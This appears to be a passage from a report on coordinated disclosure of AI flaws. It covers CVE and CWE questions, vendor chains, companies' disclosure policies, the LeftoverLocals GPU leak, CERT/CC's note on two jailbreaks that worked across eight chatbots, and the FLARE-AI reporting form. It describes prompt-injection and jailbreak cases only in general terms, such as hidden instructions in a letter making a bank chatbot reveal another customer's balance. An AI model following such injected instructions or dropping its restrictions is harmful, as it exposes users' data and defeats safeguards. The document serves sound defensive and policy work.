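Spring and three colleagues at CERT/CC and its parent institute asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Their test case was a note that CERT/CC had published without one. It warned that attackers could fool models that sort things into categories if developers had trained them by gradient descent, a standard method that reduces a model's errors in small steps. Spring and colleagues followed this flaw through the six parts of vulnerability management:

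- Discovery would change least, but many more people would count as finders. Researchers had published over 1,900 papers on such attacks since 2014.
- Report intake would suffer from meaningless severity scores. CVSS asks for the reasonable worst case, and since somebody might use the algorithm to steer a car, the flaw scored 10 out of 10.
- Analysis would be slow because researchers did not know how to remove the cause. Companies also had no inventory of the algorithms in their products, and some might call that information a trade secret.
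- Coordination would puzzle the finders, who had known about the problem for years. A coordinator would have no list of vendors to notify.
- Disclosure would set two customs against each other. Machine-learning researchers usually publish attacks without warning anyone, while security researchers usually give vendors time.
- Response would stall because scanning tools could not detect the flaw. Deployers who did find it would have no patch to install.

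Spring and colleagues then repeated the exercise for trained models, using the T-shirt attack. A trained model is easier to deal with than an algorithm because it has a name and a version. Advice can also be more specific, such as requiring uniforms at a site or using infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. They expected no more than several hundred such identifiers a year, but that estimate predates ChatGPT and is probably too low now.

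They did not firmly recommend for or against assigning identifiers, but thought trying it would at least get machine-learning researchers and security teams talking to each other.

### Is it a vulnerability at all?

People expect a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, but consider others unacceptable even once. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one message is of little use, and even thousands of missed messages may only call for routine retraining, but an easy method of getting messages past the filter is worth reporting.

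A coordinator needs to know how often the model fails, as well as whether it can fail. The developer usually has the best data on failure rates and could reject a valid report by citing statistics that nobody else can check. A reporter can also mislead the coordinator, even unintentionally, by collecting an unrepresentative set of failures.

It is also hard to call behaviour a flaw if nobody has said how the model should behave. Spring and colleagues suggested treating an acceptable error rate as a security policy, so that an attacker who pushed errors above that rate would violate the policy. This could work for a spam filter but would be much harder for a general chatbot, whose users ask for things its developer never planned for.

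CERT/CC's analysts could not agree on whether the gradient descent flaw should get a CVE identifier. Under a literal reading of the CVE rules in 2020, it qualified for a single identifier because no secure way of using the method was known. Several analysts objected that nobody owned the algorithm and that many models were not exposed to attackers. They also pointed out that many organisations require prompt fixes for anything with a CVE identifier, and this flaw had no fix.

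These analysts preferred to record it as a type of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. It already had an entry for inputs altered to fool a model, and now has one for prompt injection. According to Cisco, a working group reviews proposed AI entries. A CWE entry informs designers of a problem without triggering a deadline that deployers cannot meet, but a hospital cannot use it to check whether the product it bought is affected.

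### Who is the vendor?

Suppose a bank's chatbot reads customers' letters. One letter contains hidden instructions, and the chatbot follows them and reveals another customer's balance. A software company built the chatbot with a model that a second company had fine-tuned, or trained further, for banking. A third company developed the original model. All four organisations can do something about the flaw:

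- The original developer can train its next version to resist hidden instructions.
- The company that fine-tuned the model can check whether the extra training made it easier to manipulate.
- The software company can stop the chatbot from opening other customers' records.
- The bank can switch the chatbot off.

The software company has the best remedy, because limiting access protects customers even if the model still follows the instructions. A coordinator should therefore probably call the company first. But other products may use the same model, and the coordinator may need the model developer's help to find them. If anyone can download the model, the developer may not know who uses it either.

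Researchers also have difficulty sending reports to the right place. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, note that application builders often do not control the models in their products and may not say which ones they use. They recommend that each builder either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name its AI suppliers and link to their disclosure policies.

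A shared model resembles a shared software library, such as the one behind Ripple20, but a correction is harder to pass on to the companies that use it. A company that has fine-tuned a model has to repeat that training on the new version and test the result, which may not behave like the original. Coordinators could then have to deal with vendors that are as hard to trace as users of a shared library and that each need to do their own repair.

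### When is it fixed?

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, identified four ways in which flaws in machine learning tend to differ from ordinary ones:

1. Patches are harder to make. They often close only part of the hole, and can be expensive or make the model perform worse.
2. Many systems may stay vulnerable permanently because their vendors cannot or will not patch them. CSET compares them to old versions of Windows that no longer receive updates.
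3. A flaw may be specific to one user, because systems are often tailored to their users and change over time. Two products with the same base model may not share it.
4. Working attacks are less useful to attackers, because they often fail outside the laboratory.

Retraining may make an attack less likely to succeed without eliminating it, which makes it difficult to decide when a case is finished. Suppose retraining reduces an attack's chance of success from 60% to 5% per attempt. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try 100 times still has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^100). Even at 0.1% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is about 10%. Limiting repeated attempts, or what the model can access, may therefore matter as much as retraining.

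In Householder and Spring's model of disclosure, a fix is either ready or not. For a weakness that a system learned in training, the participants would have to agree early in the embargo on which attacks to test, how many attempts to allow and how often an attack may still succeed. Otherwise, a vendor could announce a fix after a small improvement, and a reporter could reject any fix that failed once.

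CSET expects more of the responsibility to move from vendors to users, and wants disclosures to include precautions users can take themselves. This is partly sensible, because only the deployer knows what its system is connected to. But a small clinic would struggle to judge a model's weaknesses, and a vendor could use the same argument to avoid work it could do better than its users.

CSET also recommends including working attacks in disclosures so that defenders can test their own models. This is reasonable for attacks like the T-shirt pattern, which may fail under different lighting. But CSET's view that attacks are rarely practical fits prompt injection less well. The GitLab flaw exposed private information, and Piao and colleagues cite another flaw that let attackers run code through Cursor, an AI programming tool. A coordinator should handle a working attack on such a product as carefully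 as any other exploit.

An embargo may achieve little when researchers have already described a general weakness in hundreds of papers. But the exact wording that makes one company's product reveal its customers' data is still worth keeping secret until that company has limited the damage.

### Which version is affected?

Deployers usually check whether they are vulnerable by comparing their version number with the one in the advisory. But many companies offer AI models only as an online service, and Cattell and colleagues note that users of these services often cannot see which version they are using. They also note that nobody outside the company can reproduce a flaw after the company changes the model. A researcher who reports a flaw may find a few days later that the attack no longer works, without knowing whether the company fixed the flaw, changed something unrelated or only blocked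 the example in the report.

A silent change can protect every user of the service at once, an advantage over software that deployers must update themselves. But if other vendors cannot see the original behaviour, they have less information for checking whether their own models have the same weakness. The researcher may also struggle to prove that the flaw existed.

Under current rules, a CVE record can identify an affected product by date, so a numbering authority could describe a flaw in a hosted model as present between two dates. There is also a precedent for recording flaws that customers do not need to act on. Microsoft and Google had both started publishing such records for their cloud services, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). A record for a hosted model would be more useful if the company also kept the old version available for a coordinator to test.

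The version of a downloadable model is clear, but old copies can remain in use for years. One of the two models fooled by the T-shirt had been available since 2016. Programmers had produced several implementations of the other for different toolkits, and its developers had no way to recall them all.

### What AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues studied how 264 AI vendors handled these questions in their disclosure policies. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine kinds of AI product, and found policies or security contacts for 168 of them. The other 96, or 36% of the sample, had no public way to report a flaw.

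Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies gave some guidance on AI flaws or a separate address for reporting them. The 115 "silent" ones accepted security reports but did not mention AI flaws. The remaining 103 were "restrictive": 96 had no reporting channel and seven refused reports about AI. They counted 48 companies (18%) that mentioned AI flaws, although the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refused AI reports add up to 53.

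Among the policies that discussed particular flaws, companies were much more willing to accept some than others:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Tampering with training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
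| Jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its restrictions) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that led to a recognisable security breach, but were more likely to exclude flaws in a model's output. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible. OpenAI excluded problems with model output because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its bug bounty to find weaknesses in its safeguards.

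The same attack can be a valid report at one company and out of scope at another. A coordinator with a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models could not assume that they would all treat it as a security matter or agree on a publication date, and many might not answer. Researchers who reported that invisible characters could mislead several commercial language systems got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

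Policies are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Cursor fixed its prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI. Another 49 companies whose policies did not mention AI used bug bounty platforms that had added categories for AI flaws to their forms, so researchers could at least report such flaws. The policies were also changing quickly, and more than 15 companies revised their rules on AI between January and August 2025.

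The companies' priorities differ from those of the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of 320 reported incidents involving companies in the sample, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The incident database probably exaggerates the difference because it relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive answer than a data leak that was quietly fixed.

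### The CVE Program's position

In late 2024, a member of the CVE Program's governing board warned that outsiders might decide which AI flaws qualified for identifiers if the programme did not set its own limits. By October 2025, a working group had drafted a playbook on when to assign identifiers, covering prompt injection and errors in how software loads model files. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use AI models rather than in the models themselves. The board was still considering whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

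The programme's general rules, last revised in August 2026, have no separate test for deciding whether an AI flaw is a vulnerability. Several of the ordinary tests matter a good deal for AI, however:

- A flaw must have a security impact, such as exposing data or giving an attacker more access. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a battle does not qualify.
- Getting around a defence that is "inherently imperfect" should not count, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw of its own. This probably excludes many jailbreaks.
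- A numbering authority may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to be malicious. This could cover a model that an attacker has trained to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger.
- If a fix is incomplete, the authority may assign a new identifier for what remains or keep using the old one.
- If the authority still cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the problem.

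The last rule favours assigning identifiers to doubtful AI flaws, while the working group's emphasis on applications suggests assigning fewer to models. The two can be compatible, since an authority could assign an identifier to a prompt injection flaw in GitLab's product without assigning one to every language model open to prompt injection. Weaknesses particular to one model that affect many applications are harder to handle, because giving each application a separate identifier would hide the common cause.

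### A separate process for AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues doubt that the existing system can handle problems such as bias. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of its design, whether or not it affects security. Their proposed process, coordinated flaw disclosure, has four main parts:

1. Developers would publish a longer version of a model card, a document that describes a model, to set out what it is for and what it should not do.
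2. The stated scope could expand to include common uses that the developer had not foreseen.
3. An independent panel would settle disputes and unusual cases.
4. Automated checks would help people report and reproduce flaws.

The panel would address a weakness in current practice, since a company that receives a report about its own model often also decides whether the behaviour was intended. For example, if a developer advertised a model as unbiased but rejected a complaint that it treats one group unfairly, the panel could compare the complaint with the model card and ask for a test on a representative sample. To do this well, it would need access to the model, people who understand both statistics and the use in question, and the developer's acceptance of its decisions.

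If the scope stated in a model card determines what counts as a flaw, developers have an incentive to promise very little so that they can avoid reports. The provision for unforeseen uses would help if someone other than the developer could invoke it.

Others think existing channels are enough. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database that answers an attacker's query because a badly written application passed it on. The database is working as designed, so the application needs the fix. NVIDIA would ask whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether an identifier would help users fix that model. It expects both answers to be no in almost every case, with a possible exception for models deliberately poisoned during training.

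This approach sends most reports to someone who can act on them and avoids identifiers for weaknesses that all models share. StackAware, a company that advises on AI risk, raised a related objection after CISA suggested tracking model flaws with something like the CVE system. It argued in *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* that CVE records already create a lot of noise and that AI's unpredictable behaviour would make this worse.

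NVIDIA's argument is less convincing when application builders cannot see or change the model they depend on. If a new version of the model is much easier to manipulate than the last, dozens of builders may have to add the same defence. A shared identifier would let them see that they have the same problem, even if each has to protect its own product.

A second reporting system would also have drawbacks. Reporters already have to choose between VINCE and VINCE-NT, and many AI flaws could fit both a security process and a flaw process. For example, the bank's chatbot might reveal private data and also treat some customers unfairly. Separate teams could then set different publication dates for the same model's flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* recommends adding AI standards to established frameworks such as the CVE Program, which would make conflicting dates less likely.

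Security flaws in AI products should probably stay in the existing disclosure system, because its coordinators already know how to keep an embargo and reach many vendors. A separate panel makes more sense for bias and harmful advice, which require different experts and often don't need to be kept secret. People who report problems should not have to work out which team to contact. A single form could send each report to the right team, or to both.

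## AI flaws that national coordinators have handled across developers

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University already takes reports about AI on the same form as reports about other software. Two of its teams, CERT/CC and the newer AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), handle them. One case that CERT/CC has published concerned the processors that run AI models, and most of the companies treated it like any other hardware flaw. Another concerned the models' behaviour, but the public record includes only one company's reply.

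### The AI Security Incident Response Team

AISIRT started work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The Software Engineering Institute (2023) announced the team on 28 November. Greg Touhill, who directs the institute's CERT division, said in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* that CERT/CC had been receiving many reports of incidents such as attacks on algorithms. The team's sponsors are in the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

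The AI Security Incident Response Team responds to threats and incidents involving AI and researches how to handle them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*. The Software Engineering Institute also wanted the team to support the response work that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for. The team continued after President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

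AISIRT works more like a group of specialists attached to CERT/CC than a separate coordinator. It brings in machine-learning practitioners, threat researchers, network engineers and outside experts when a case needs them. It focuses on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use, so a flaw in a consumer chatbot may not be its first priority.

Before the team existed, CERT/CC had published a note on a flaw in Cylance, an antivirus product that uses a machine learning model to recognise malicious files. Cattell and colleagues point out that the flaw did not get a CVE identifier.

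Touhill and Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT's work, presented their early lessons at a security conference in 2024. They argued that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that existing security processes are mature enough to adapt. They also found that flaws occur in every part of an AI system, that the systems' complexity makes problems harder to diagnose, and that good tools for finding flaws do not exist yet. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

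Householder and others at the institute wrote a paper the same year about their experience coordinating AI cases. *FLARE-AI* cites it to show that CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE have started to include AI flaws in their normal work.

Neither the institute's announcement nor Infosecurity Magazine's report of the talk gives a number of cases, so the team's workload is hard to judge. CERT/CC's published notes describe individual cases in more detail, but they omit any that the teams declined or closed without publishing.

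### LeftoverLocals, a leak from graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the calculations for language models. A program running on a GPU keeps the data it is working on in a small, fast store called local memory. On some GPUs, one program could read data that another had left there. Tyler Sorensen of the security company Trail of Bits discovered this flaw and named it LeftoverLocals.

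Trail of Bits showed in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that one user of a shared computer could reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. The attacker had to be able to run programs on the computer already, and the company found no way to attack from a website. The AI model was not at fault, and the same leak could expose data from other programs that use a GPU, such as image processing software.

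The case ran as follows:

1. On 8 September 2023 Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC, which replied three days later, began contacting vendors and set a provisional publication date of 11 December.
2. AMD acknowledged the report on 14 September and Qualcomm a day later. On 22 September the case went to the Khronos Group, an industry body that maintains standards for programming GPUs.
3. NVIDIA replied on 29 September that its products were not affected.
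4. On 22 November, after vendors asked for more time, Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024.
5. In the last week, Qualcomm reported a patch for some devices, Apple replied for the first time, and Google reported that some GPUs from Imagination Technologies were also affected.
6. On 16 January Trail of Bits and CERT/CC published.

The provisional date gave vendors 91 days, about twice CERT/CC's default of 45, but the embargo lasted 130 days from the first report. Trail of Bits says vendors had 125 days. A long embargo was reasonable because some fixes involved firmware or new processors.

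The Khronos Group already worked with companies that used its standards, so it could introduce Trail of Bits to the right people at several affected vendors, which a list of security contacts could not do. Sorensen was an invited member of the group, which probably made the approach easier. Coordinators could look for similar bodies in other AI cases, although nobody maintains an equivalent standard for how a chatbot should behave.

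The companies' replies and remedies varied widely:

| Company | Reply | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Affected | A new operating mode, in driver updates from May 2024 |
| Apple | Affected; first replied on 13 January | Fixes in its M3 and A17 processors; some older devices also appeared to be patched |
| Qualcomm | Affected | A firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Affected | A new driver release in December 2023 |
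| NVIDIA and Arm | Not affected | None needed |
| Microsoft | The behaviour was "by design" | None |

Google also planned to include protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in updates to its ChromeOS operating system on publication day.

Apple's late reply left little time to check its products. Trail of Bits had retested some devices on 10 January and found that an iPad Air seemed to be patched but a MacBook Air with an M2 processor was still vulnerable. Apple's statement in the CERT/CC note thanked the researchers for their collaboration, although Trail of Bits wrote that Apple had not engaged with the disclosure.

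Imagination released its fix in December, but Trail of Bits did not learn that any Imagination GPUs were affected until two days before publication. CERT/CC may have known sooner, because vendors' answers in VINCE are normally hidden from reporters until publication.

The CERT/CC record lists 12 vendors. Five were affected, six were not, and Google has no status. This is much more complete than the record for MadeYouReset, where only 40 of 119 vendors had a definite status. The record omits Qualcomm, although the text of the note names Qualcomm's GPUs as affected. It also lists Vivante Health, a digital health company, as not affected. Vivante is also a brand of GPU, so CERT/CC may have contacted the wrong company.

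The affected GPU makers all share one identifier, CVE-2023-4969. Under the current CVE rules, each would probably get its own, because NVIDIA's and Arm's products kept programs' data separate, which shows that a secure design was possible. Because the identifier is shared, a deployer who reads that CVE-2023-4969 has been fixed still has to check which maker's GPUs the fix covers.

### Waiting for AMD's fix

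AMD took far longer to fix the flaw than the embargo lasted. The company first promised protections from March 2024, according to SC Media, but the first driver updates came in May. In July 2025 it was still aiming to release some Windows drivers that October, 21 months after the flaw was made public. Keeping the flaw secret until every driver was ready would have left users of all the other companies' products uninformed for almost two years.

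The fix is also off by default. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* explains that the new mode stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears leftover data between them. AMD leaves it off because it can slow the GPU down, especially when many programs would otherwise run at once. That default is sensible for a home computer with one user, but the administrator of a shared server has to know about the flaw, find the setting and accept the loss of speed.

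Until then, deployers could avoid sharing a GPU between users who did not trust each other. They could also change every GPU program to clear its local memory before finishing, but Trail of Bits warned that this would be difficult because the relevant code is often deep inside other companies' libraries.

### Two jailbreaks that worked on several chatbots

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes the second case, two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its restrictions that worked on several companies' products with almost exactly the same wording. Changing one company's driver or processor could not fix this. David Kuszmar reported one jailbreak, which used a fictional scenario, and Jacob Liddle reported the other, which asked the chatbot how it should not answer.

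The first jailbreak affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second affected all of them except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity by itself, but thought the risk was greater because so many services shared the weakness.

CERT/CC contacted the companies at different times:

| Date in 2025 | Companies notified | Notice before publication |
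|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 50 days |
| 18 March | Meta | 38 days |
| 8 April | X, for Grok | 17 days |

CERT/CC published the note on 25 April and gave no reason for the staggered dates. It may have learned later that the other two chatbots were affected, or had trouble finding the right contact. Microsoft is not on the list of notified vendors, although its Copilot is named as affected. CERT/CC did not explain this either, but it may have expected OpenAI to deal with the flaw because Copilot used OpenAI's models.

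Only DeepSeek had a published statement. It said on 27 March that its chatbot had made up the confidential details it seemed to reveal, and that no real information had leaked. It called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in the system's design, and promised to keep improving the model's protections. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak and "unknown" for the second.

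DeepSeek's "not affected" label is hard to defend if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. DeepSeek did not deny that the technique worked, and CERT/CC named DeepSeek among the affected services in the same note. CERT/CC could have added its own comment beside DeepSeek's answer but did not.

The other six companies are all listed as "unknown", with no statement. Yet CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some companies may have replied privately or made changes that CERT/CC could see, but readers cannot tell which companies acted.

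OpenAI gave no statement this time, but it did respond when Kuszmar reported an earlier jailbreak of one of its models. In CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), OpenAI thanked Kuszmar and said that it was constantly working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks. A company may find it easier to comment when its chatbot is not being compared with seven others.

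### What a fix meant for the jailbreaks

The note's advice on solutions is a single sentence about the changes the companies had made. It gives no version numbers, dates, or tests that a deployer could run, so a company that had built a product on one of these models could not use the note to find out whether its product was still vulnerable. CERT/CC also did not assign a CVE identifier, so scanning tools had no identifier to search for.

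DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral had also released models that anyone could download and run, and changes to the companies' own services would not have reached downloaded copies.

The changes were probably incomplete even on the companies' websites. RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* traces many weaknesses in generative AI to basic properties of the data, the model's design and the goals used in training. These weaknesses can persist across versions and may be hard to eliminate. Blocking the reported wording would stop people from copying it, but someone could find another version of the same trick.

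The embargo still had some value because it gave five of the companies seven weeks to block a technique that worked almost unchanged on all of them. CERT/CC also described the techniques only in general terms when it published, which was sensible because it could not promise that every service was protected.

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so notifying it would trigger China's two-day reporting rule if the jailbreak counted as a security vulnerability. DeepSeek maintained that this was only a jailbreak, so the company might not have had to report it. The information would have been of limited use to an intelligence service, since anyone with a chatbot account could try similar techniques.

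### Whether AI needs its own process

*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that applying existing disclosure methods to AI security is "doomed to fail", whether they come from cybersecurity or from the reporting of other AI problems. It highlights three difficult issues: protecting companies' rights in their data and models, getting the right organisation to take ownership of a flaw, and determining what information others need in order to learn from a report. AISIRT takes nearly the opposite view, that security teams can adapt their existing processes.

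LeftoverLocals supports AISIRT's view as it applies to the hardware and software around a model. The flaw could expose private conversations with an AI system, but CERT/CC needed no new method to coordinate its disclosure. Some flaws in AI agents don't need one either, such as the ordinary programming error in the MS-Agent toolkit that CERT/CC disclosed in March 2026.

The jailbreak case fits *Mind the Gap* better, especially on ownership, since none of the seven companies that heard about the problem publicly accepted it as its own vulnerability. But "doomed" is too strong. CERT/CC found contacts at all seven and told them before publication. Companies also stay silent about ordinary flaws, as many did about MadeYouReset. The bigger difference from ordinary flaws is that CERT/CC had no clear way to tell whether a chatbot had been fixed.

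CERT/CC could do more to check which chatbots are vulnerable than it did in 2025. Anyone can send messages to a hosted chatbot, so it could run the same test conversations on every service before the embargo and again just before publication, then report how often each attack worked. It would need to keep some of the conversations private so that companies couldn't just block those exact words. Testing would take staff time and would not cover every variation, but deployers would learn much more from the results than from a status of "unknown".

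### From a workshop to a shared reporting form

Kuszmar and Liddle's jailbreaks affected several developers, and CERT/CC took on notifying them. Many people who find flaws in AI do not know that CERT/CC exists. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a form released in June 2026, is meant to solve this by letting people send one report to several organisations.

The idea came from a 2024 workshop on independent evaluation of AI, led by people from Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Participants wanted a standard format for reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. McIlvenny spoke at the workshop and co-wrote the resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025).

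HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bug bounty programmes, supported the general approach. HackerOne backed independent scrutiny of AI and the adaptation of methods from cybersecurity (Cohen and Sherrets, *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*). Bugcrowd welcomed a proposed "Disclosure Coordination Center" and called for legal protection for researchers who stay within a company's published rules. Without such protection, terms of service that forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection can discourage people from looking for flaws.

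FLARE-AI responds to the demands for a standard report and better sharing. It sends reports to existing organisations rather than creating a new coordination centre. It cannot give researchers legal protection, which its designers still consider essential.

FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw is broader than CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which Spring and colleagues use. CERT/CC's definition covers only violations of a security policy, while FLARE-AI's also covers violations of policies about safety and other undesirable effects. People could therefore use the same form to report a biased hiring model or a GPU that leaks data.

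### Five gaps in the existing forms

Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues from other universities, AI companies and CERT/CC designed FLARE-AI after comparing 12 existing forms. The forms came from AI developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, and databases of AI incidents. The researchers found five main problems.

Many AI researchers did not know where to report flaws. They were often unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, and fewer still knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. It was also hard to find out what would happen after they submitted a report. Of 12 reporting forms, only three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight belonged to organisations that coordinated with others.

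The forms also covered different problems. Some accepted only vulnerabilities, and others only incidents that had already happened. Google divided attacks through prompts into four categories, but its bug bounty programme accepted only three. Forms that covered similar problems often classified them differently, so one organisation could not easily use another's reports.

The amount of information they asked for varied enormously:

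| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security flaws) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

Longer forms did not always include the right questions. A developer needs to know the model's version and whether the reporter used it on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Most forms had only a field for the model's name or a space for other details. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the reporter had already published the flaw or would soon, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

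The fourth problem matters most for disclosure across several developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. A researcher who wanted to tell them all had to fill in a separate form for each company. McIlvenny made the same point from the coordinator's side, saying that the person who finds a problem in one system usually isn't checking whether other vendors have it too.

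The fifth problem was the lack of advice about material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children. A well-meaning researcher could break the law by attaching such material to a report as evidence.

### What the 49 experts wanted

Between June and August 2025, the designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the experts were from AI developers and 14 were academic researchers, but only four were from coordination bodies (two from CERT/CC and one each from CISA and MITRE). Others worked for incident databases, bug bounty companies and AI safety organisations.

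People who reported flaws wanted a short form, while those who received the reports wanted as much detail as possible. Security specialists asked for a format compatible with CVE and CWE records. Academics wanted to separate harm to individuals from harm to society. Child safety experts warned that a form could end up distributing illegal material.

The group was a reasonable mix for designing a form but less suited to deciding how several organisations should manage a case together, because few members did that work. It was also mostly North American and European, although some affected AI developers are in China.

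### How FLARE-AI sends a report

A report goes through these stages:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. If the answer to the third question is yes, the form explains which authorities to contact and does not accept the report.
3. Otherwise, the form asks only the questions that fit the earlier answers. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
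4. Based on the affected system, the form suggests company policies that the flaw may violate and organisations that might want the report.
5. The reporter can download the finished report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and databases. FLARE-AI then sends it through direct connections or official email addresses.

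The reports are in a format that other programs can read, so a recipient can load one into its own system without retyping it.

Greg Strom, a software engineer at the institute, built one of the direct connections, which links to CERT/CC's VINCE platform. When a report arrives, CERT/CC and AISIRT review it and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies. McIlvenny said this would let them examine a flaw across platforms and issue CVE identifiers and public notes. The 2025 jailbreak note had no CVE identifier, so some reports will probably lead to a note without one.

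CISA now uses VINCE-NT, so a report sent to CERT/CC through VINCE does not automatically become a CISA case. If the flaw affects critical infrastructure, the reporter may need to report it to CISA as well, or rely on CERT/CC to pass the report on.

### Little evidence so far that it works

Longpre and colleagues have tested whether people can use the form, but not whether it leads to fixes. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They had trouble with ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, among other things, and the designers corrected these problems.

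The tests did not measure whether the form leads people to report more flaws, helps recipients sort reports faster or improves coordination. *FLARE-AI* leaves all three questions for future research. The amount of information the form covers is also weak evidence of its quality, because its designers chose the criteria on which it scored highest.

The form also does not yet properly support flaws that spread through a supply chain, for example when a company fine-tunes another developer's model. This gap is serious because reporters are least likely to know who is affected in these cases. FLARE-AI can suggest the developer of a model that the reporter names, but it cannot find companies that use the model in their own products, such as a bank that uses it in a chatbot.

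Easy distribution may also make flaws harder to keep secret. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a flaw sent to 30 recipients, each with a 1% chance of leaking it, would stay secret about 74% of the time. Some possible recipients are databases that publish AI problems, so reporting an unfixed flaw to one of them and the developer at the same time could make it public before anyone had agreed to an embargo.

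When several developers share a flaw, reporting it first to one coordinator would be safer. The coordinator could set an embargo and then notify the companies, and public databases could receive the report after publication. A complaint about bias that needs no secrecy is better sent to everyone at once.

### Whether anyone has to act on a report

Recipients of a report sent through FLARE-AI are not obliged to act on it. A developer can still decide that a jailbreak is outside its policy, and CERT/CC can still decline a case. Organisations that connected to the system agreed only to receive reports.

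CERT/CC's rules could work against reports sent to everyone at once. CERT/CC considers whether the vendor is responding when it decides whether to take a case, and it cannot yet know this if a report reaches the developer and VINCE at the same time. The two teams may have to hold such reports and check again later, or adapt their rules for them.

When a report goes to many recipients, each may also assume that another is handling it. Incident databases can record a flaw but not fix it, and a developer may wait for the coordinator to contact it. The form would work better if every report with several recipients named one as the lead and set a date by which that recipient had to accept or decline the role.

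Some laws may impose duties that the FLARE-AI form does not. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell the authorities about serious incidents, and a provider could first learn of one from a FLARE-AI report. The provider would still have to report it to the authorities itself, because FLARE-AI does not prepare submissions for regulators.

FLARE-AI's designers chose not to store reports centrally, which avoids creating another collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. But this means a reporter cannot rely on FLARE-AI to detect when nobody replies. It could track replies by storing only a case number, the recipients and whether each had answered. The list of recipients could still reveal something about an unfixed flaw, but much less than the report would.

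## What AI-found flaws do to secrecy and capacity

When AI finds flaws in ordinary software, nobody has to argue about whether they count as vulnerabilities. But coordinators have far more flaws to handle, and someone else with a similar AI model may find the same flaw while the vendors are still keeping it secret.

### Reports, valid reports and catalogued flaws

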